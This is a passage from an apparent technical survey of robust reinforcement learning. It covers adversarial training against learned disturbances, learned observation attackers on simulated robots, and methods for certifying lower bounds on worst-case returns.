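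Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any set of reward functions, there is a reward for which maximum-entropy training gives the policy with the best worst-case performance across the set. Finding that reward exactly requires already knowing the best policy, but they propose an approximation. On ten small problems with five actions and five possible reward functions, the approximation achieved 91% of the best possible guarantee on average, compared with 60% for choosing actions at random.

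This reply is strongest for reward changes, where the penalty can exactly match the set of changes an engineer fears. For transition kernels, the exact penalties above apply to rectangular balls, which let the kernel change independently in each state. An engineer who fears a linked change, such as the same wrong mass in every state, therefore gets a guarantee against a larger adversary class than necessary.

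## Training against a learned adversary

A penalty can replace an adversary only if someone has solved the adversary's problem analytically. Nobody can do this for a simulated robot whose feet slip and strike the ground, so researchers let the adversary learn by trial and error, as the agent does. This works for almost any disturbance that a simulator can produce, but the agent's return against a learned adversary does not guarantee robustness.

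### The algorithm

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues set out the procedure that most later work follows. At each step, the agent and the adversary both observe the state $s_t$. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, the adversary chooses a disturbance $b_t$, and both affect the next state. The agent receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, so the game is zero-sum. If $\mu$ is the agent's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's, the objective over a run of $T$ steps is

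$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Bigr].$$

The disturbances are forces on parts of the body that the researchers chose for each robot.

| Robot | What the agent controls | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | The cart under the pole | Centre of the pole |
| HalfCheetah | Six joints | Torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | Two joints | Centre of the body |
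| Hopper | Three joints | Foot |
| Walker2d | Six joints | Both feet |

The adversary can therefore do things that the agent's own motors cannot, but it is still limited in where it can push. It can never push the Hopper's torso, for example. Its budget is the largest force it may use, and with a budget of zero, the method reduces to ordinary training.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give the agent's and the adversary's neural networks random parameters.
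2. Freeze the adversary, run the two together, and use the recorded runs to adjust the agent towards higher reward. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the agent and adjust the adversary in the same way towards lower reward for the agent.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies settle or the time runs out.

The adversary has to keep learning because an agent that trains against one fixed adversary may learn to counter only that adversary's habits.

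Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per robot in this way and 50 without an adversary. They reported that, even when nothing disturbed the robots, adversarial training gave higher average returns on all of them except the pendulum, where both methods did equally well. The best single agents differed less. Adversarial training raised the best return from 5,093 to 5,444 on HalfCheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on Walker2d, but slightly lowered it on Swimmer and Hopper. When the researchers changed the torso's mass or the friction with the ground, the adversarially trained agents generally kept more of their return.

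The adversaries' behaviour was easy to interpret. If the pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed it further over. If the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so that the cart had to go faster to stay under the pole. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, since the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

### Two reasons why there is no guarantee

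Let $K$ be the stated adversary class, $N$ the part of it that the adversary's network can represent, and $\hat\kappa$ the adversary that training produced. For a finished policy $\pi$, the return against $\hat\kappa$ exceeds the true worst case by

$$\underbrace{R(\pi,\hat\kappa)-\min_{\kappa\in N}R(\pi,\kappa)}_{\text{search gap}}\;+\;\underbrace{\min_{\kappa\in N}R(\pi,\kappa)-\min_{\kappa\in K}R(\pi,\kappa)}_{\text{representation gap}}.$$

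Neither part can be negative, so the measured return is an upper bound on the worst-case return, but a guarantee requires a lower bound.

The earlier example with two states and a single number $\lambda$ shows how large the representation gap can be. The agent's return is 0 if the adversary alternates between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$. If the adversary's network can only output one constant value, the lowest return it can cause is 4.986. If training stops at $\lambda=1/2$, the return is 5, so the search gap is only 0.014. Further training would barely lower the return, and an engineer might conclude that the worst case is about 5. A network that reads the current state would have no representation gap, because it could choose $\lambda=0$ in one state and $\lambda=1$ in the other.

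More generally, if the agent has no memory and the adversary can choose independently in each state, at least one worst-case adversary is a fixed function of the state, which a large enough network can approximate. The representation gap matters more if the agent has memory that the adversary's network cannot track.

The search gap is easiest to see when several attacks with the same class and budget target the same agent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports such a comparison for attacks that falsify observations. The attacks could change each component of an observation by at most 0.15, and the agents had trained without any defence.

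| Attack | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Following the gradient of a value estimate | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Changing the agent's action as much as possible | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Using a value estimate trained for the attack | 489 | 268 |
| Learned attacker | −660 | −872 |

The learned attacker made the HalfCheetah agent run backwards, whereas the gradient attack reduced its return by only a fifth. An engineer who tested only the gradient attack would therefore have underestimated the worst case. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the learned attacker because training a neural network may not find the best attack, so the true worst-case return may be even lower.

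Reducing one gap can widen the other. For example, a larger network can represent more adversaries but may be harder to train. We saw a similar trade-off earlier, when learned attackers did less damage after researchers relaxed the attackers' speed limit, even though they could still use every slow attack.

### When alternating updates make a system unstable

The training can also fail to settle. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case simple enough to analyse exactly, in which the system is linear and the costs are quadratic:

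$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad c_t=x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top R_u u_t-w_t^\top R_w w_t.$$

The agent chooses the control $u_t$ to minimise the total cost, and the adversary chooses the disturbance $w_t$ to maximise it. The last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances. It replaces a fixed limit on the disturbances, as the penalty does in Morimoto and Doya's pendulum experiment.

In the paper's one-dimensional example, $x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t$, with $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. The agent uses the rule $u_t=-Kx_t$ and the adversary uses $w_t=-Lx_t$, so each step multiplies the state by $a=2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. The system is stable if $a$ lies between −1 and 1. Starting from $x_0=1$, the total cost is then

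$$\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-a^2}.$$

Suppose that training starts with $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$. The system is stable, since $a=0.63$. As the adversary improves its rule, $L$ rises, and $a$ reaches 1 when $L$ is about 2.47. The numerator is still about 9.5 at that point, so the cost grows without limit as $L$ approaches it. The adversary therefore has no best response, and Zhang, Hu and Başar found that even extremely small updates took it directly into the unstable region.

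Starting with $K=-6.6$ avoids this problem. To make the system unstable, the adversary would need an $L$ of about −4.87, where its penalty would outweigh the damage, so it settles at $L=-2.56$ instead. But if the adversary then stays frozen while the agent improves, the numerator is $K^2-12.6$, because the adversary's penalty is subtracted from the agent's cost. As $K$ rises towards −2.92, $a$ approaches 1 while the numerator is about −4, so the agent's cost falls without limit. The agent does best by pushing its own system towards instability, because the adversary's penalty outweighs the agent's other costs. This is a flaw of optimising against a frozen opponent, since a real disturbance would not keep growing regardless of the penalty.

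Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that training converges under two conditions:

- The first policy must be robustly stabilising, which means that the system stays stable even under the adversary's best response. In the example, this holds for $K$ between about −6.66 and −4.95. The system is stable without a disturbance over the wider range from −8.22 to −3.78.
- The adversary must find its best response again after every small step by the agent. The size of the agent's step also has to stay below a limit that depends on the system.

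Every later policy is then robustly stabilising too, and the policies approach the equilibrium, which is $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$ in the example. Solving the game's equations for this policy gives an actual guarantee. From $x_0=1$,

$$\sum_t\bigl(x_t^2+u_t^2\bigr)\ \le\ 33.97+2.07\sum_t w_t^2$$

for every sequence of disturbances, even if they do not follow a linear rule.

The researchers used the $H_\infty$ norm, a measure of how strongly the controlled system amplifies disturbances, to find a suitable first policy. A policy is robustly stabilising exactly when this norm, suitably weighted, is below 1. For $K=-4.6$ it is about 1.33. After they adjusted $K$ to bring the norm below 1, even simple alternating updates, with one step for each side, reached the equilibrium. But in other simulations, some versions with several adversary steps per round failed from a robustly stabilising start.

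The proof assumes exact gradients and linear dynamics, so it doesn't cover walking robots. Pinto and colleagues also set a fixed limit on the adversary's force instead of penalising it, which removes the agent's incentive to make the adversary incur penalties. But their algorithm still optimises each side while holding the other fixed, which can cause problems even without a penalty.

### Populations of adversaries

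*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. We can illustrate this example with invented returns.

| Gait | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk slowly upright | 7 | 7 |

If the current adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. The adversary then switches to the south, the robot learns to lean south, and the cycle repeats. The robot never learns to walk upright, because leaning into the wind works better against any single wind direction. After each of its turns, the robot earns 10 against the current adversary, but its guaranteed return is 0.

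Adding randomness to the adversary's network does not necessarily help. Networks for robot control usually draw a new random force at every step, so the gusts tend to cancel out and the robot never meets a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction. If training instead keeps two adversaries, one for each wind direction, and picks one at random for each run, leaning averages 5 and walking upright averages 7. The robot then learns to walk upright, which is the gait with the best guarantee.

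Vinitsky and colleagues tested this idea with adversaries that added a disturbance to each of the agent's actions. The adversaries started with different random parameters, and each learned only from the runs it took part in. The total amount of simulated experience was the same regardless of the number of adversaries. After training, the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, first for changes to the torso's mass and overall friction, then for a harder test in which different body parts had different friction.

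| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, uneven friction | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| HalfCheetah, uneven friction | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant, uneven friction | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

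On Hopper, a single adversary slightly lowered the return in the easier test, while three adversaries raised it by 73%. On Ant, the number of adversaries made almost no difference. All of these figures are averages over the altered conditions, so they are weak evidence about the worst case.

The researchers also paired agents with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while agents trained against three held up against both. The single-adversary agents had therefore found a poor solution to the max-min problem, despite their good final training scores.

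This result conflicts with the 2017 experiments, where a single adversary seemed enough. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the form of the adversary explains the difference. Forces on hand-picked parts of the body may resemble changes in mass and friction more closely than altered actions do. They also note that their adversaries may be unable to represent many of the tested changes, in which case even perfect training would not cover them.

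Adding adversaries does not always improve robustness. On Hopper, robustness increased up to three adversaries and then generally declined. With a fixed amount of experience, each adversary in a larger population learns less, and the agent may spend its time exploiting weak opponents.

### Herds and how many adversaries are enough

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, ask how many adversaries it takes to approximate the worst case. They define the distance between two adversaries as the most that any policy's return can change when one replaces the other. Suppose we build a group, or herd, by repeatedly adding an adversary that is more than $\epsilon$ from every current member, until no such adversary remains. Every adversary in the class is then within $\epsilon$ of some member of the herd, so for every policy, the worst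 return over the herd is within $\epsilon$ of the worst return over the whole class.

This part of the theorem is sound, but the herd can need far more adversaries than Dong and colleagues conclude. They say that about $r_{\max}/\epsilon$ are enough, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two adversaries in the class, but their theorem gives this number only as a minimum. Suppose the agent and the adversary each choose ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent's return is the largest difference between corresponding numbers. The adversary does best by copying the agent's choice. For an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives 10 adversaries, but every choice must have a herd member within 0.1 of it in all ten numbers, which takes at least $5^{10}$ adversaries, or almost ten million.

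Another of their theorems concerns adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has a 1% chance of coming close enough to the worst adversary, 299 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But if an adversary is described by ten numbers, and each must fall in the right tenth of its range, the chance per draw is one in ten billion, and the same confidence takes about 30 billion draws. The theorem also applies only to a fixed policy, whereas the agent's policy changes throughout training.

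In practice, Dong and colleagues let the adversaries in the herd learn. They prove that this leaves the max-min problem unchanged, because the worst of several freely chosen adversaries is no worse than a single worst one. The herd's benefit is therefore that it may search better for that worst adversary.

Their working algorithm does change the problem. In each round, it estimates the agent's return against every adversary, updates only the $k$ most damaging ones, and trains the agent on its average return against those. If the returns are 2, 6, 7 and 9 and $k=2$, the agent is trained to raise the average of 2 and 6 rather than the worst return alone. The researchers do this to keep an unlikely worst case from dominating the training. But training may then lower the worst return if doing so raises the second-worst by more.

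In the final test, each finished agent faced ten new adversaries trained against it, which used the same kinds of forces as those in Pinto and colleagues' work. The table shows each agent's normalised return against the adversary that lowered it most.

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Population | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
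| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The herd has the best score on every robot, but its scores vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.23. The population's low score on Walker2d is partly due to poor walking, since it scored only 0.43 even without a disturbance, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training.

### Linear adversaries

A simpler adversary can also be easier to train. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper from Amazon and New York University, describes an adversary that shifts the next state by a small vector $\delta(s,a)$. In the researchers' preferred version, $\delta$ is a linear function of the state and action, and its length is at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, after they rescale the states to a standard size. The agent learns its value estimates from the shifted states.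 To avoid cycles, they train two adversaries and pick one at random for each run.

They compared the linear adversary with random noise and with a "white-box" adversary, which reads the agent's value estimate and moves the state in the direction that lowers it fastest. They scaled the robots' masses and friction over a wide range and measured the area under the curve of returns. The linear adversary gave the most consistent improvement across the tasks. Compared with ordinary training, it clearly improved robustness on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but not on HalfCheetah or Humanoid.

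This is surprising because, if the value estimate is correct, the white-box direction is the most damaging one possible for a very small shift. Stanton and colleagues suspect that the estimate is often wrong, so its gradient may point towards states where the estimate is unreliable rather than states that are bad for the agent. Another possible reason is that a linear adversary must apply the same rule in every state, so its shifts are linked across states, as the effects of a wrong mass are. The white-box adversary can choose an unrelated direction in each state. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also measures average performance over the altered conditions, so it does not show that the linear adversary comes closer to the worst case.

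*Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reduces the number of adversary parameters in another way, by defining the adversary's goal in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "the car always keeps a safe distance". The paper describes the resulting adversary as more expressive, but the logic enriches only the goal and does not by itself allow new disturbances.

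### Learned attackers on observations

The same alternating procedure can train an agent against false observations. When the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so it can learn with any standard algorithm and needs no access to the agent's network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* calls alternating training against such an attacker ATLA.

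Training the agent against a fixed attacker is the harder half of the procedure, because the agent has to infer the true state. On a small grid with traps, the attacker could make an agent without memory walk into a trap repeatedly. A planning program found a policy with only eight memory states that almost eliminated the effect of the attack. Such programs can't handle simulated robots, so the researchers gave some agents a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

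They trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's return under the most damaging of six kinds of attack, which together included hundreds of attackers.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| Smoothness penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
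| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA, with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA, with memory and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Memory alone adds little robustness, but it helps an agent that trains against an attacker. The smoothness penalty from the previous section adds protection, especially on Ant. ATLA alone does badly on Ant, perhaps because the attacker has to choose a change to each component of the observation, and is harder to train with Ant's 111 components than with Hopper's 11.

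*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes the attacker's problem smaller. A false observation harms the agent only by changing its action probabilities, and a video game may have just 18 actions even though each observation is a whole image. The paper's attacker, PA-AD, therefore has a "director" that learns in which direction to push the action probabilities, and an "actor" that computes the permitted false observation that pushes them furthest in that direction.

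In principle, this division does not weaken the strongest attack. When the action probabilities in one state move along a straight line, the return either never rises or never falls. If a small change in some direction lowers the return, a larger change in the same direction lowers it at least as much. At least one of the strongest attacks therefore changes the probabilities as far as possible, so the director only has to search over directions.

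Planning ahead also makes the attacker stronger. Many earlier attacks were what Sun and colleagues call myopic, because they made each of the agent's actions as bad as possible without considering what followed. A learning attacker can instead let the agent make a few harmless-looking moves that lead to a trap.

Sun and colleagues call an attack's formulation optimal if every exact solution of its objective is one of the most damaging adversaries in the class. PA-AD and the attacker used in ATLA both meet this standard, but many simpler attacks do not. Training may still fail to find an exact solution, so the search gap remains. PA-AD also requires access to the agent's network, which developers have when they test their own agents.

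### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an attacker roughly doubles the work, and a weak attacker makes the agent look too good. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid both problems in theory by calculating which actions an attacker could cause. Let $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ be the set of actions that a deterministic agent might take in state $s$ when its observation may be off by the permitted amount. The worst-case value of an action then satisfies

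$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

As before, the equation has exactly one solution. Finding $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ exactly is hard when the policy is a neural network, but convex relaxation quickly computes upper and lower limits on the network's outputs. These limits give a set that contains $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and perhaps some actions that no attack can cause. By the containment argument, minimising over this set gives a lower bound on the true worst case, as a guarantee requires.

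WocaR-RL, the practical algorithm from the previous section, trains another neural network to approximate this solution from recorded experience. For continuous actions, it searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may not find it. The estimate can therefore be too high, so it is not a certificate. During training, the estimated and measured worst cases rose and fell together, but on different scales because the algorithm rescales rewards.

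The method also trains the agent to favour actions with a high worst-case value, and it applies a smoothness penalty that is weighted more heavily in states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. On the simulated Walker2d, the agent earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than one trained against PA-AD, and its training took about half the samples and half the running time.

Liang and colleagues also tested it on four video games, where attackers could change each pixel's value by up to 3 on a scale of 255. The table shows the average scores in one of the games, BankHeist.

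| Training method | No attack | Gradient attack | Attack on the best action | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| Smoothness penalty | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| Radial | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-RL | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

The three defended agents look almost equally safe under the gradient attack, but clearly different under PA-AD. Against the ordinary agent, however, PA-AD left a score of 102, while the simpler gradient attack reduced the score to 0. The learned attacker had failed to find a more damaging attack within the same limits, so it is still necessary to test several attacks, even when one is the strongest on average.

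### Adversaries that leave the task solvable

If the adversary is too strong, the agent can fail to learn anything. Pinto and colleagues noted in 2017 that an adversary with enough force can always keep the robot from moving forward. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. Such an adversary can bias the experience the agent learns from and even make the final policy less robust. Zhai and colleagues address this with a constraint based on dissipation, a concept from control theory that limits how much energy a system can store relative to what its surroundings supply.

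An impossible task also makes the max-min problem useless for choosing a policy. Suppose a robot can walk in two ways, with these invented returns.

| Gait | No wind | Moderate wind | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Careful | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Both gaits have a guarantee of 0 when the adversary class includes the storm, so the guarantees give no basis for choosing between them. Removing the storm from the class raises the careful gait's guarantee to 6 and the other gait's to 2, which makes the careful gait the better choice.

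We can turn this into a general rule by allowing only disturbances under which some policy still earns at least a chosen amount $c$:

$$K_c=\Bigl\{\kappa\in K:\ \max_{\pi}R(\pi,\kappa)\ge c\Bigr\}.$$

With $c=5$, the rule removes the storm and keeps the moderate wind. But applying the rule exactly requires solving the task separately for every disturbance. It also doesn't ensure that a single policy can earn $c$ against all the disturbances it keeps. In the earlier three-state example with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, for each kernel some policy earns 4.74, but no stationary policy guarantees more than 2.37 over both.

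Adjusting the adversary's budget requires less computation. Stanton and colleagues suggest using the largest budget that does not noticeably lower the agent's return in the undisturbed task, which an engineer can measure during training. This keeps the task solvable but may leave the agent with little robustness. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the rule produces policies much like those from ordinary training.

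Leaving out the storm does not make the choice of gait any worse, since neither gait earns any reward in a storm, but the careful gait's guarantee of 6 then no longer covers storms.

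## Proving a lower bound for a trained policy

A certificate gives a lower bound on a policy's worst-case return over a stated class of adversaries, whereas a test against a learned attacker gives only an upper bound. Researchers can compute a certificate for a trained policy without knowing how it was trained. Most certificates so far cover false observations, and a few cover changed dynamics.

### Bounds on single decisions

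In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) considered one decision at a time. Their agent uses a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The method assumes that the true state lies within some distance $\epsilon$ of the observed state, and each sensor can have its own $\epsilon$, since angles and speeds have different scales. For each action, it computes a lower bound on the network's output over all possible true states. The agent then takes the action with the highest bound.

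The calculation passes intervals through the network layer by layer. The difficulty lies in units that turn an input $z$ into $\max(z,0)$. If the possible inputs to such a unit run from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the method encloses the unit between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\ \le\ \max(z,0)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

This gives the whole network a lower bound that is linear in the observation and therefore easy to minimise, but the bound loses some accuracy. For a unit with inputs between −1 and 1, the lower line reaches −0.5, although the unit's output is never below 0.

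Lütjens and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to avoid pedestrians. A larger $\epsilon$ led to fewer collisions under both noise and attack. The bounds limit the network's output but do not certify the return. The method assumes that the network has learned the optimal values exactly. Even if it has, those values are defined for an agent that acts optimally after the current action, and an adversary that falsifies one observation can falsify the next one too.

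The earlier three-state example of false observations shows how much this matters. The optimal value of every state is 100, and one wrong action lowers it by only 1 point. Whatever the agent sees, it can therefore certify a value of 99 for both actions. An agent that starts in $S_1$ and breaks the tie by always taking action 1 stays there forever and earns nothing, because it repeats the same mistake at every step, even though each decision loses at most 1 point.

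A stricter approach is to prove that the attack cannot change the action at all. If this holds in every state that the agent visits, the return is the same as without an attack. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give a formula for agents that decide by a vote. The agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of its observation and takes the action that the network picks most often. If the two leading actions have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the votes, no change to the observation shorter than

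$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\bigr]$$

can alter the decision. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of $1.28\sigma$, while shares of 55% and 45% give only $0.13\sigma$.

The closest vote in the run therefore limits the certificate for the whole run. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is wasteful. In the video game Pong, the agent's actions hardly matter while the ball is flying away from its paddle, but one changed action then is enough to void the certificate. *CROP* (2021) can tolerate changed actions by following every run they might lead to and taking the lowest total reward. However, the number of runs can double at each step where the adversary can choose between two actions.

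### Smoothing a whole run

*Policy Smoothing* bounds the total reward directly. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before it acts. The adversary adds a change $\epsilon_t$ of its own, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, within a total budget $B$:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|^2}\ \le\ B.$$

The noise helps because it partly masks the adversary's change. For a single observation, let $p$ be the probability of a good outcome without an attack. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about telling two probability distributions apart, identifies the event of probability $p$ that becomes least likely when the adversary shifts the observation. For Gaussian noise, this event occurs when the noise in the direction of the shift is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A shift of length $B$ lowers the event's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$,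 so the probability of the good outcome cannot fall below this value.

The same formula would work for a whole run, treated as one long observation, if the adversary fixed all its changes in advance. But the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has drawn, and the adversary can use this to choose its later changes. Suppose a run has two sensor readings, and the adversary shifts the second only when the noise in the first was positive. A plot of the two noisy readings would then show a round cloud cut in half, with one half displaced. The lemma still identifies the worst event, but the event can have such a complicated shape that its probability is very hard to calculate.

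The adaptive version of the lemma gets around this by simplifying the adversary without making the worst case any better for the agent:

1. An adversary that chooses at random does no more damage than the best of its possible choices, so only deterministic adversaries matter.
2. We can let the adversary spend its whole budget, since a longer shift only makes the worst event less likely.
3. At the last step, the noise forms a round cloud, so only the length of the shift matters and not its direction. We can therefore point the last shift in a fixed direction.
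4. The length of the last shift is whatever remains of the budget, which the adversary's previous shift determines. The last two shifts together then act like one fixed shift, and we can replace them with a single shift of the same combined length at the earlier step.
5. Repeating this back to the start leaves one shift of length $B$ in the first observation.

The problem is now the same as for a single observation, so the original formula holds for the whole run:

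$$\Pr[\text{good outcome under attack}]\ \ge\ \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\bigr).$$

This means that no task is more fragile than an artificial one in which the first observation decides everything. It does not imply that attacking the first observation is the best strategy against a real agent.

To bound the average return, we apply the formula to the event that the total reward is at least $x$, for every $x$. If $p_x$ is the probability of this event without an attack and rewards are never negative, the expected total reward under attack is at least

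$$\int_0^\infty\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_x)-B/\sigma\bigr)\,dx.$$

The probabilities $p_x$ come from test runs with noise but no attacker. Each certificate in the paper is based on 10,000 runs and has a confidence level of 95%.

### How to read a certificate

Suppose an agent has to balance a pole for 200 steps. It adds noise with $\sigma=0.2$ to its observations, and the pole stays up to the end in 9,800 of 10,000 test runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Here it shows with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 96.8%. For an attack budget of 0.2, the smoothing formula then gives a lower bound of $\Phi(1.85-1)$, or about 80%, on the success rate under attack.

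| Part of the certificate | In this example |
|---|---|
| Adversary class | False observations that may depend on everything so far |
| Budget | Total size of 0.2 over the whole run |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Bound | Success in at least 80% of runs, so an expected return of at least 160 |
| A disturbance it leaves out | A heavier pole |

The heavier pole is outside the class at any budget, because it changes how the system moves and not what the agent sees.

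The budget covers the whole run, so a sensor that is wrong by only 0.02 at every step uses $0.02\times\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.28, which exceeds it. A new certificate for a budget of 0.28 would guarantee success in 67% of runs. For a constant error of 0.1, the guarantee would be practically zero. The certificate is therefore more useful against an attacker that strikes rarely than against a badly calibrated sensor.

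The 95% confidence level accounts only for luck in the test runs. Unless those runs were unusually lucky, the 80% bound holds against every adversary in the class. It applies only to the agent with its noise switched on, in the environment where the engineers ran the tests.

Some certificates involve no adversary. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. The buyer adds random noise to the sensors and motors and counts a run as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. After 45 runs without a failure, the buyer can be 90% confident that at most 5% of runs fail under that noise.

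This result does not directly cover attacks, but if the sensor noise is Gaussian and independent at each step, the smoothing formula gives a worst-case certificate from the same 45 runs. With the noise left on, the agent succeeds in at least 74% of runs against any observation attack with a total size of up to $\sigma$.

### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

A good average return can hide rare disasters. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certified the exponential utility of the total reward $R$:

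$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta R}\bigr],\qquad\beta<0.$$

A more negative $\beta$ gives bad outcomes more weight. With $\beta=-0.4$, a policy that returns 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise has a utility of 5.4, although its expected return is 9. A policy that always returns 7 has a utility of 7. The utility is never above the expected return, so a lower bound on the utility is also a lower bound on the expected return.

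The method builds on *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023). It considers every probability distribution over runs within a certain distance of the attack-free distribution, instead of searching through attacks. By the containment argument, the worst case over this larger class is a valid bound for the attacks. Finding that worst case is a convex problem, which duality reduces to a search over two numbers. The algorithm estimates the result from test runs with 99% confidence.

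If the budget $\epsilon$ limits the sum of all absolute changes to the observations, the method allows distributions within a total variation distance of

$$2\Phi\Bigl(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Bigr)-1.$$

Li, Panda and Xiang derive this limit by assuming the adversary changes only the first observation. The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma implies the same limit for an adversary that changes every observation, so the assumption does not weaken the certificate.

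They certified policies for landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole and maintaining a machine, with noise of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Policies trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, even when the certificate was for the ordinary average. In the landing task, the bounds rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

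The machine task suggests why. A repair costs 2 before the machine fails and 5 afterwards. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading is less likely to delay the repair until after the machine fails. But a policy that is too risk-averse makes many unnecessary repairs.

Risk-averse training had its largest advantage at large budgets, where the certificates are least informative. With the noise used for the spacecraft, the formula above gives a distance of 0.38 at a budget of 0.05 and 0.95 at a budget of 0.2. The experiments used budgets of up to 1, and over most of that range the method has to allow for almost any distribution of runs, so the bound must be close to the policy's lowest possible return.

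### Certificates for changed dynamics

A certificate for a wrong transition kernel needs a different argument. One approach is to limit how much a wrong kernel can cost at each step. Let $\rho$ be a policy's average reward per step under the nominal kernel $\hat P$, and let $h(s)$ measure how much better it is in the long run to start in state $s$ than elsewhere. Writing $r(s)$ and $\hat P(s'|s)$ for the rewards and transitions under this policy, we have

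$$\rho+h(s)=r(s)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s)\,h(s').$$

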